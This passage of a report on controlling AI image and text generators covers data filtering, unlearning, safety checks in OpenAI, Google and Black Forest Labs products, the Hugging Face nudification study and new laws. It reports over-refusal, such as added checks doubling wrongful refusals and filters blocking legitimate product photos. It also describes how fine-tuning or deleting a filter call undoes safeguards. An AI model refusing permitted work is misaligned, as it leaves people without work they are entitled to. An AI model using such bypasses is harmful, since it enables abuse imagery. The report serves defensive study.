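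A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if a prompt supplies it, and circuit breaking makes that harder. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, though no combination withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If the same applies to images, filtering would work better for Pikachu than for violence. Suppression also has a better record with Pikachu.

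### How much harder is it to undo?

Three other experiments used the same suppression method, RMU, as a comparison. RMU retrains a finished model so that its internal representation of unwanted text moves towards a random vector. Each team then counted how many fine-tuning tokens the model needed to predict text on the blocked subject as accurately as a model trained on all the data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data to block medical knowledge while trying to retain biology. They removed either whole documents or single medical tokens, which they could replace with a placeholder. In their largest models, removing tokens made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing documents.

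*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) built on it with a method called SGTM. Text labelled as biology can change only certain neurons and attention heads, which the developer sets to zero after training. This helps when the classifier misses a biology article. A model trained on filtered data learns normally from that article, but with SGTM the article mostly changes the biology neurons anyway. SGTM slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

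In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In the table, 1 is the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo RMU in each experiment.

| Experiment | Parameters | RMU | Document filtering | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 1 | 6.5 to 7.1 | 7.1 (SGTM) |
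| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 1 (on a filtered model) | 0.7 | 14 (DETER) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 1 | 1.5 | 13 (token removal) |

Filtering worked better than suppression wherever researchers applied RMU to a model trained on all the data. The advantage of document filtering ranged from 1.5 to about 7 times, and no single multiple describes it because the experiments used different subjects, model sizes and filters. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU in addition to filtering, which explains why filtering alone looks weaker in their experiment.

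DETER also shows that suppression and data control can be combined. Its advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But undoing DETER took only 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01% as much text as the model was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues likewise concede that even 300 million tokens isn't very much for someone already equipped to fine-tune a model.

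### One training run for several kinds of user

A hospital may need medical knowledge that a public chatbot shouldn't have. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each kind of user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM, which adds a small module for each restricted subject during training, so the developer can switch modules on or off in a single model. For five combinations of subjects, GRAM took a fifth as much training as five filtered models.

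Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that GRAM closely matched filtering. In a model with 800 million parameters, they separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The switched-off subjects were harder to recover by fine-tuning than subjects removed by ordinary unlearning, but the test used only about half a million tokens.

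In an experiment on children's stories, the number of removable topics was raised from 4 to 20. Performance on retained topics stayed near normal, but the model became slightly better at the switched-off topics, so separation weakened a little as the list grew. The experiment covered far fewer topics than a list of 2,000 artists and actors would.

The idea only partly carries over to images. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues built a similar version of MMJiT, with a removable module but no split captions, balanced accuracy was 0.91 instead of 0.95.

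### Costs, updates and public weights

The routes differ most in when the developer has to decide what to block.

| Route | Main cost | Needed before training | Adding a concept later | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled suppression | Setup for each concept, sometimes slower generation | Nothing | New name, examples or a retrained module | Users can usually leave the control out |
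| Weight edit | Seconds to hours | Nothing | A new edit from the original weights | The edit stays, but training or merging can weaken it |
| Filtered data | Labelling, a full training run, some lost quality | The list and a reliable classifier | Another training run | No control to delete, but users can teach the concept |
| Separated knowledge | Labelling, a modified training run | The list, labels and sometimes split captions | Another training run | The developer can withhold the removable part |

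Filtering the training data with a classifier adds little to the cost of training a new model, but applying the same filter to an existing model requires retraining it from scratch. If an actor asks to be excluded the day after release, the company can respond within minutes using UCE or SPEED, while filtering would only take effect in the next model.

Controlling the training data also requires good labels for the entire dataset, not just a list of names. Missed images teach the model what it was supposed to avoid, and overly broad labels remove useful material. Rathi and Radford's results partly ease the worry that filtering would undermine controls that rely on the model's knowledge of the blocked content. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, though they struggled to separate one medical field from another. That could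 be a problem for a service that wants different rules for different restricted subjects.

The comparison changes most when the model is released publicly. Users can delete a separate safety module, but a Pristine model released without its unsafe branch has no such module to remove. To generate the unsafe concept, they would have to teach it to the model or obtain the missing branch. Like ETC's damaged layer, this protection works only if the developer has never published the complete version.

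Filtering gives more protection when the concept is harder to teach. Creţu and colleagues found that removing children from the training images gave limited protection in closed models and none in open ones, and that the models lost some generality. Filtering may work better in language models because specialised knowledge takes more data to restore. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of datasets and tests they took their biology material from cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle would hardly exist for a popular cartoon character such as Pikachu, because pictures of it are plentiful.

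Sundara Rajan and colleagues write that methods for finished models, such as suppression, remain necessary alongside their own because new restrictions can arise after training. They add that generators still need safeguards while in use. A developer could therefore filter or separate the concepts it already knows about, suppress new ones as requests arrive, and filter or separate those too when training the next model. This would also keep the suppression list shorter, which should limit collateral damage.

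## What is observed in public image and text generators

In the experiments described so far, researchers could inspect the model, choose the blocked concepts and count every picture. With a public service, outsiders can only send requests and examine the outputs. Anything else they know about its controls comes from the developer, mostly through system cards, the safety documents that companies publish alongside new models.

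### Checks around a company's own model

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for the system's different checks. Before ChatGPT generates an image, a classifier screens the request and can block it. A second model, trained to reason about written content policies, then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished image. These checks are all decoupled controls, but unlike SafeCtrl, they withhold the whole image.

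OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images and had the model generate them. An automated grader decided by a consensus of ten judgements which results broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of those each check caught. The test covered the standard instant mode and thinking mode, which reasons about the request first. OpenAI has trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. So few of the results in that mode were forbidden that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

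| Mode | Forbidden images drawn | Caught by prompt check | Caught by image check | Caught by either | Missed, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 0.84% |

Together, the two checks missed 3.9% of forbidden images in instant mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. If their mistakes were independent, they would have missed 2.9% and 12.1%. The second check therefore helps nearly as much as it would if the mistakes were independent, presumably because an innocent-sounding prompt can still produce a plainly forbidden image.

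The training in thinking mode cut the share of forbidden images by more than two thirds, but the share that got past both checks hardly changed. The remaining forbidden images were probably the ones that were harder to recognise. Developers therefore can't calculate the benefit of a new layer by multiplying its success rate by those of the existing layers.

The card also shows how a company can add an open category to its list. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the model's infographics were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded by writing an image version of its existing policy on biological risks, which the checking model now applies to every input and output. Weight edits have had the most trouble with open categories, and OpenAI does not report changing the image model in this case. It tested the check on 772 images but says only that the accuracy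 was comparable to similar checks on text.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results by subject. The table gives some of them for Sunburst, one of two new models.

| Subject of the test prompts | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
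| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The service blocks nearly all sexual prompts, so it depends almost entirely on its filters for this subject. For the other subjects, most test prompts produce a picture that the grader accepts. Some of the percentages are based on very few pictures. Those for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single image.

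Flare, the other new model, showed forbidden pictures for 1.41% of all prompts, and Images 2.0 did so for 1.64%. None of these differences is statistically significant. In April, OpenAI reported a figure of about 0.9% for Images 2.0, so the numbers in the two cards are not comparable and can't be used to track progress.

In adversarial tests by White Circle, a security company, newer models produced forbidden nudity more often than their predecessors. EURweb reports that the rate rose from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for Flare, and from 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. OpenAI's own figures for sexual prompts show a lower rate for Flare (1.04%) than for Images 2.0 (2.07%), but these rates may represent only two and four pictures, respectively. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for another version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

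Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers the model behind Nano Banana 2, lists filtered training data, several kinds of safety training and filters in the product, but gives no failure rates for images. OpenAI's video generator has safety layers much like those of its image service. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, classifiers check the prompt, the video frames and a transcript of the audio.

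Neither company lists a component like SafeCtrl's, though they may use one without saying so. Published information about large services shows that decoupled filters can work at scale, but it provides no evidence about decoupled suppression inside the image.

### Photographs of people who are on no list

The long block lists in the experiments consisted of names. With an editing tool, the user supplies a photograph and doesn't need a name. In January 2026, users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in pictures posted there.

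Changing part of a picture to fit a written instruction takes no specialised software. Photo-editing programs call this function "generative fill", and most models that handle both text and images have it. A developer can't suppress it without losing ordinary edits such as removing a lamp post. The control therefore has to judge the photograph and the request together, and linear edits to a model handle such combinations badly. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 lists a check that examines uploaded images and prompts together for malicious edits.

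Hosting platforms leave such checks to whoever publishes a tool. The largest platform is Hugging Face, where users had posted over 2.9 million models by July 2026, along with 1.5 million "Spaces", small apps that run a model in the browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face in *Unmoderated by Design* for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit.

One study collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their outputs, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. This method would miss checks that run elsewhere, such as in an outside service that the Space calls, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

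The few Spaces with an output check mostly used Stable Diffusion's old safety checker. Its documentation has little information about how well it works. The model description in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* is just "More information needed".

Bouchaud and Semenzin then gave the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture so that no real person was involved, and did not try to bypass any safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied. One request per model is too few to establish a failure rate, but the result shows that most of these popular models had no working control against the most obvious form of the request.

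To find out what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests for a week and answered each one with an error message instead of an image. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified them, and a person spot-checked the results. The model classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 650 requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% (roughly 50) targeted a minor.

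Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high for the platform as a whole. People whose requests other services refuse may be overrepresented, because they have fewer alternatives than someone who wants to remove a background, which almost any editor can do. And since the Spaces always failed and kept no record of accounts, a user who reworded a request five times may be counted five times.

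Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of requests in the study, so a control that blocked every celebrity perfectly would have left nearly all requests untouched. The other people pictured were apparently private individuals, though some may have been AI-generated, and no developer could have listed them in advance. Lengthening the list would hardly help, so the control needs a rule about what users may do with pictures of any real person.

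A platform could enforce such a rule without redesigning the models. AI Forensics recommends filtering prompts and scanning outputs across all image Spaces, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. It has also built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate images of this kind, according to a 5 August update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The prototype found Spaces on Hugging Face that could. Automatic detection is therefore feasible, but the page gives no error rates.

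A ban on one platform can also move the problem to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another sharing site, banned them. Each model was built to recreate a real person's likeness.

### Suppression in downloadable models

At least one developer of open-weight models, Black Forest Labs, suppresses concepts before release and has published results. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how it filtered pornography and known child abuse images out of the training data for FLUX.2. The company then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to stop them from generating sexual images of real people or children, whether from a prompt or an uploaded photograph. This suppression is in the weights, so it isn't decoupled, although the company also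 supplies separate filters.

An outside firm, Cinder, tested five FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts, and people judged the results. The fine-tuning reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. The smaller versions, which Black Forest Labs expects people to use most on their own computers, failed least.

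These results from a newer generation of models are encouraging, but the company commissioned the tests itself. The published comparison shows each model's failures only relative to those of the worst model, so a reader can't tell how often FLUX.2 fails. The comparison also covers only two kinds of content, and the ratings of general image quality beside it wouldn't show whether the models had become worse at, say, medical illustrations or classical nudes.

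The tests did not measure what happens when users train the models further. Black Forest Labs expects that undoing its suppression would take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That is plausible, since the training data was also filtered, but experiments with language models showed that harmless fine-tuning can quickly undo suppression. At least the filtering continues in FLUX 3, the next generation, as Black Forest Labs (2026) lists "safety-filtered" images in its summary of the training data.

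When people run a model on their own computers, only some of its use is publicly visible. On Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page, Hugging Face counts 320,657 downloads in a month and lists 65 adapters, 26 fine-tuned versions and one merge. Anyone can inspect these published variants, and Black Forest Labs says it asks websites and businesses that misuse its models to take them down. Outsiders cannot see the prompts people type at home, the pictures they get, or the variants they do not publish. The number of users is also uncertain, because one person can download a model many times.

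The licence for FLUX.2 dev requires users to run filters or review images by hand. Black Forest Labs may check compliance by contacting known deployers at random, but these don't include private users. The company released one of the smaller FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require filters at all. On its page for that model, *flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA tells users to set up content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves.

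The direct way to check whether a published variant was trained on child abuse images is to generate such images with it, which auditors must not do. The people who trained it may also have disguised the prompt words that produce them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for traces in the model's weights, its text embeddings and the denoising process, without finishing an image. This is still a proposal, and the paper recommends controlled experiments to test it.

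### Harmless requests that services refuse

The figures for forbidden images mean little without the rate of wrongful blocks. OpenAI published both for an earlier image generator, the one in GPT-4o, in a March system card (OpenAI, 2025). Adding refusals by the chat model to the checks on prompts and images cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

The extra layer prevented about a third of the remaining failures and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. The test set came from conversations in which testers tried to break the rules, so ordinary users would probably meet both kinds of error less often. Still, the comparison fits the earlier finding that DALL-E 3 refused far more harmless prompts through ChatGPT than through the developer API. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no figure for wrongful refusals, so the lower failure rates of these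 models could come from better judgement, more refusals, or both.

User complaints give some idea of what services wrongly block. *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum by someone in the lingerie trade, reports that the model produced product pictures for months and then began to refuse them. *Nano Banana is unusable because of the new safety filters* describes a refusal of what the poster calls a completely safe prompt, with only the code "IMAGE_OTHER" as an explanation. Individual complaints can't establish how often this happens, and people rarely post when a filter works. The complaints do show that a business can suddenly lose the use of a tool to a filter it can't see or adjust.

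Language models have the same problem, and developers often report it in a form that is hard to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives a 10.4% change in "unjustified refusals" from the previous version. Without the starting level, a user can't tell how often either version refuses a reasonable request.

Some developers use a separate classifier that works with any model. OpenAI offers one free of charge, up to a rate limit, and describes it in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI measures its accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve:

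$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and precision, $P(R)$, is the share of its flags that are correct at that recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that guesses at random gets a score close to the share of harmful texts in the test, so the same score can be good in one test and poor in another. The classifier scores 0.950 for sexual text, 0.790 for hate, 0.673 for instructions for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. It again does better on the broad category of sexual content than on categories that depend on the writer's intent.

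OpenAI doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly flags content in a typical setting, or how much delay or computation it adds. Nearly all the Spaces in the AI Forensics study had no output check although a free one was available, so price can't be what keeps small developers from using one. It seems more likely that they aren't required to or aren't interested.

The classifier would not have solved the whole problem on those Spaces, because it checks images in only six of its 13 categories. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. For pictures of that kind, companies rely on more specialised tools. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploads to find new ones. Fingerprint matching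 can't detect an image that a model has just created. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five classifiers for new abuse images on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish how accurate they are. OpenAI's list of safety documents now includes a card for its own abuse-image classifier.

Wrongful flags may also affect some groups of people more than others. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifier may react to the mere mention of a demographic group, because hateful texts in the training data often mention such groups. To counter this, it generated sentences from templates like "[subject] is selfish" and labelled them hateful when the subject was a group such as Latinos, but not when it was an object such as a black blanket. With 69,000 synthetic examples, an earlier version's score for hateful content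 rose from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the examples reduced the bias "to some degree". It doesn't report wrongful flags by group, so the card doesn't show whether harmless posts by or about Latinos still set off the classifier more often than others.

### What audits leave open

None of these tests measures how common harmful images are in practice. The news report *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week from its image models. If one in a million of those were a forbidden image that the checks had missed, that would be more than 3,000 a week. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and the failure rates of around 1% in the system cards can't replace it, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and says they don't represent normal traffic.

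In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks down child abuse images, found 6,310 AI-generated pictures that counted as abuse material under UK law. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that this was about 40% more than in all of 2025. Some of the increase could reflect better searching. The true number is certainly higher, since people often share such material through private messages and closed storage. The count also doesn't identify which generators made the pictures, so it can't show whether they came from services whose controls failed or from models that had none.

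Outsiders usually can't tell which layer failed, either. A refusal may come from the prompt check, the chat model or the image check, and a harmful picture means all of them failed to stop it or some were switched off. Even careful readers can confuse the layers. In a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited press coverage of AI Forensics' work as showing that seven of nine Spaces undressed a woman in a picture. However, Bouchaud and Semenzin report testing the models that power those Spaces. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a filter in the Space could block a picture that the model would generate.

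AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release from a company that sells detection of AI content, reports that ChatGPT with Images 2.0 and Recraft v4 both refused to make identity documents for minors in their consumer apps. Both made them when the same request came through the developer API. This suggests that the image models could make the documents and that something in the apps caused the refusals, but only the companies can tell whether the API lacked a check or had one that failed.

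## What law and courts ask of suppression

Outsiders often can't tell whether an image service lacked a safeguard or had one that failed, but in the European Union the difference can now decide whether a company may legally offer the service. Two new bans in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

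### Who the EU ban binds

The first ban concerns AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second concerns child sexual abuse material. Seck and Maier (2026) describe in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* how the Grok affair led to investigations under existing platform and data protection law, and to calls for further rules. The Council of the EU approved the amended Act on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

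The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets different tests for providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider of a general-purpose generator also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making this material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, although national criminal law may still apply to them.

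The ability to draw such pictures is not illegal in itself, as the Irish law firm William Fry points out in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, the ban should not stop providers from developing that ability. EU law therefore accepts suppression here and does not require removal. Under the final text, a filter outside the model can count toward compliance. Companies do not have to build permanent safety blocks into their core software, although Euronews (2026) reported after the provisional agreement in May that they would.

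The ban covers realistic pictures that show a real, identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in explicit activity, without their consent. Cartoons, nudes that depict no identifiable person, and pictures made with consent remain legal. An edit that suppresses nudity in general would block much of this lawful material, while a list of celebrities' names would miss most of the people users try to undress. Providers of systems meant for intimate images must also include a way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent, which requires a component outside the image model.

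### What counts as enough

According to recital 12, a safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and can be shown to prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection. Methods that limit what a model learns and methods that limit what it shows are equally acceptable under the recital. William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone. The American firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, advises providers to prioritise filtering the training data and classifying inputs and outputs.

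Neither the article nor the recital sets a maximum failure rate. Their wording also differs, and the article's requirement that safeguards "reliably prevent" the outcome sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood. A regulator could reasonably treat the low failure rates in OpenAI's own tests as the state of the art, or ask how many forbidden pictures still reach users in a normal week. The popular open models that undressed a person at the first plain request would be harder to defend if they do so again when someone repeats the request.

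Because adequacy depends on the state of the art, a control that is sufficient one year can be inadequate the next. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. Decoupled controls suit this duty well because they are easy to update.

Much about the EU's bans remains open. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on them and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. Before the bans took effect, Lithuania's communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how to divide this work (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

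The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with €2 million up to €140,000.

These provisions set no matching penalty for a provider that blocks too much, for example by refusing every nude, including lawful art. The recitals justify the bans as narrowly tailored restrictions on freedom of expression, but a cautious company will probably refuse all nudes rather than use the more precise control that the definition calls for.

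### Published weights

Shortly before the negotiations ended, AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions should not answer for other people's misuse. The final text partly reflects this position. It limits corrective measures to what is reasonable for the system given how the provider released it, with open-source releases as the example. Nobody can expect a developer to recall copies from private computers. But the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover the practices that Article 5 bans.

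Under the regulation, a provider is responsible for foreseeable outcomes that occur "without requiring significant technical modification", including foreseeable ways around its safeguards. That phrase may be the most important one for open models, but the regulation doesn't define it. Retraining a model on new pictures would probably count as significant, while deleting one line that calls a safety filter probably would not. On that reading, a detachable control may be adequate on a company's own website but inadequate in a download. Developers who publish weights would do better to filter the training data or build the suppression into the weights, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2.

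It may also be unclear who the provider is. The bans apply to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system. Someone who uploads only a model's weights could argue that the provider is whoever builds an app around them, such as the operator of a Hugging Face Space. That person is often an amateur with no safety staff.

### Prevention and takedown in the United States and Britain

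ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions Two Weeks* contrasts the EU, which focuses on generators, with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the British media regulator Ofcom, which focus on posted content. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones that look authentic. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

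The Act does not require a developer to stop a model from producing these images, so under the Act a company that runs both a social network and a generator has to take the picture down but can leave the generator unchanged. The duty to find identical copies does not help against a generator that can make a slightly different picture each time. Other laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material, still apply.

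In Britain, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, has been an offence since February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The law applies to users and sets no standard for a model's safeguards. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also covered tools, with an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse images. This offence resembles the EU's test of intended purpose, but not its test for general-purpose systems with poor safeguards.

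The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms and search services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers generative AI in certain settings, for instance where users can share what they make. After the Grok affair, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, but in February 2026 it said it could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of how the Act treats chatbots.

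| Rule | Before a picture exists | After someone posts it |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Providers need adequate safeguards | Providers must correct reported misuse |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No duty on developers | Platforms have 48 hours to remove it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Users must not create or request it | – |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered services must assess and reduce risks | Covered services must remove illegal content |

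Suppression helps only with the middle column. Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the ban, told TechCentral.ie that before it, victims had been left to seek a remedy after finding an image (*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Takedown is still necessary because images also come from models that no regulator can reach.

### China's numbers

Chinese regulators have written down the kind of figures that the EU leaves out. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a set of basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard with the same approach, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document has these thresholds:

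| Item | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries |
| Test questions for generated content | At least 2,000 |
| Acceptable answers, in a sample of 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals, in a sample of 300 questions the service should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals, in a sample of 300 questions the service should answer | At most 5% |

The last two rows are a strength because they test for both harmful output and refusals of harmless prompts, so a service can't pass by refusing nothing or everything. Safer image services tend to refuse more harmless prompts too, which makes a rule that checks both much harder to satisfy than a rule on harmful output alone. The EU ban has no comparable requirement.

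The size of the keyword list is much less informative. The document requires the list to cover 17 kinds of risk, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight and at least 100 for each of the other nine. These minimums add up to 2,500 of the required 10,000 entries, and the provider can choose how to distribute the rest. A provider might meet the total with 10,000 spellings of the same few hundred terms. A keyword also can't distinguish a history lesson about a massacre from praise of it.

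A service passes the main refusal test if it refuses at least 285 of 300 questions, or 95%. A service that refuses 93% of such questions in general would still pass about one test in ten by chance. More importantly, providers assemble their own question banks, and a model tuned to familiar questions may do worse on those from real users. The percentages also count every failure equally, whether it is a rude joke or instructions for a weapon.

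Refusal rates are a poor measure of suppression inside a picture. When asked for a naked figure, SafeCtrl draws a clothed one instead of refusing. That could pass the test of generated content but would presumably fail the refusal test. If SafeCtrl wrongly altered a harmless picture, the error would not count toward the limit on refusals.

The figures measure how closely a service follows a list, regardless of what is on it. One of the 17 categories covers pornography and violence, while others cover inciting subversion of state power and damaging the national image. A high score can therefore mean that a service protects people from abuse, silences political criticism, or both. A numerical standard makes it easy to audit a service for either purpose.

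### Characters, pictures and lyrics

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney for copyright infringement in a federal court in California. They argue that its subscribers can get pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions by asking for them. They also argue that Midjourney could prevent this, since it already limits violence and nudity, and other AI services have measures to protect copyrighted characters. The studios want an order that would stop Midjourney from offering its image and video services without such measures. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit in September 2025, alleging that Midjourney had restricted some videos of protected material and then lifted the restriction.

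In its answer, filed in August 2025, Midjourney relies mainly on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. On blocking, it argues that people have legitimate reasons to draw famous characters, such as making non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas and offering social commentary. It also points to its terms of service, which forbid users to infringe copyright.

The experiments support the studios' position on feasibility. Named characters are easier to suppress than nudity or violence, and ETC blocked most of them even on a very long list. The same study supports Midjourney's concern about lawful uses, because ETC also damaged characters it was supposed to leave alone. A block on Darth Vader would also stop a newspaper cartoonist from using the model to draw a politician in Vader's helmet. Whether the studios may demand blocks that also prevent lawful uses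 is a legal question that can't be settled with benchmarks.

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. In January 2025, the court approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against such output and apply similar ones to new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that a guardrail has failed, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate, and the court can settle disputes.

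The arrangement suppresses lyrics in the model's output and gives rights holders a way to complain. It doesn't require Anthropic to delete lyrics from the model's weights, and it left the dispute over training unresolved. In March 2025 the judge refused to temporarily bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics, partly because the set of songs was large and poorly defined. The same problem affects guardrails, because someone has to supply the text they should recognise.

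Blocking prompts has already ended one legal claim in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but dropped its claim about the model's outputs during the trial in 2025, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the weights did not store the photographs. But a week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained memorised song lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction.

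Whether suppression is enough depends largely on whether appeal courts and courts elsewhere treat a model's weights as an infringing copy. If only outputs can infringe, an effective filter can give a rights holder most of the protection a court would order against future infringement. If the weights are a copy, the infringement remains even with a perfect filter, and each download of published weights repeats it.

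### Three demands, two remedies

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, mainly argues that suppressing outputs and removing information are different remedies, and that neither can replace the other. A model may still produce something similar to a training example after that example is deleted, and blocking an output doesn't undo the use of the example. The paper adds that even a fully controlled output can cause harm, depending on what people do with it.

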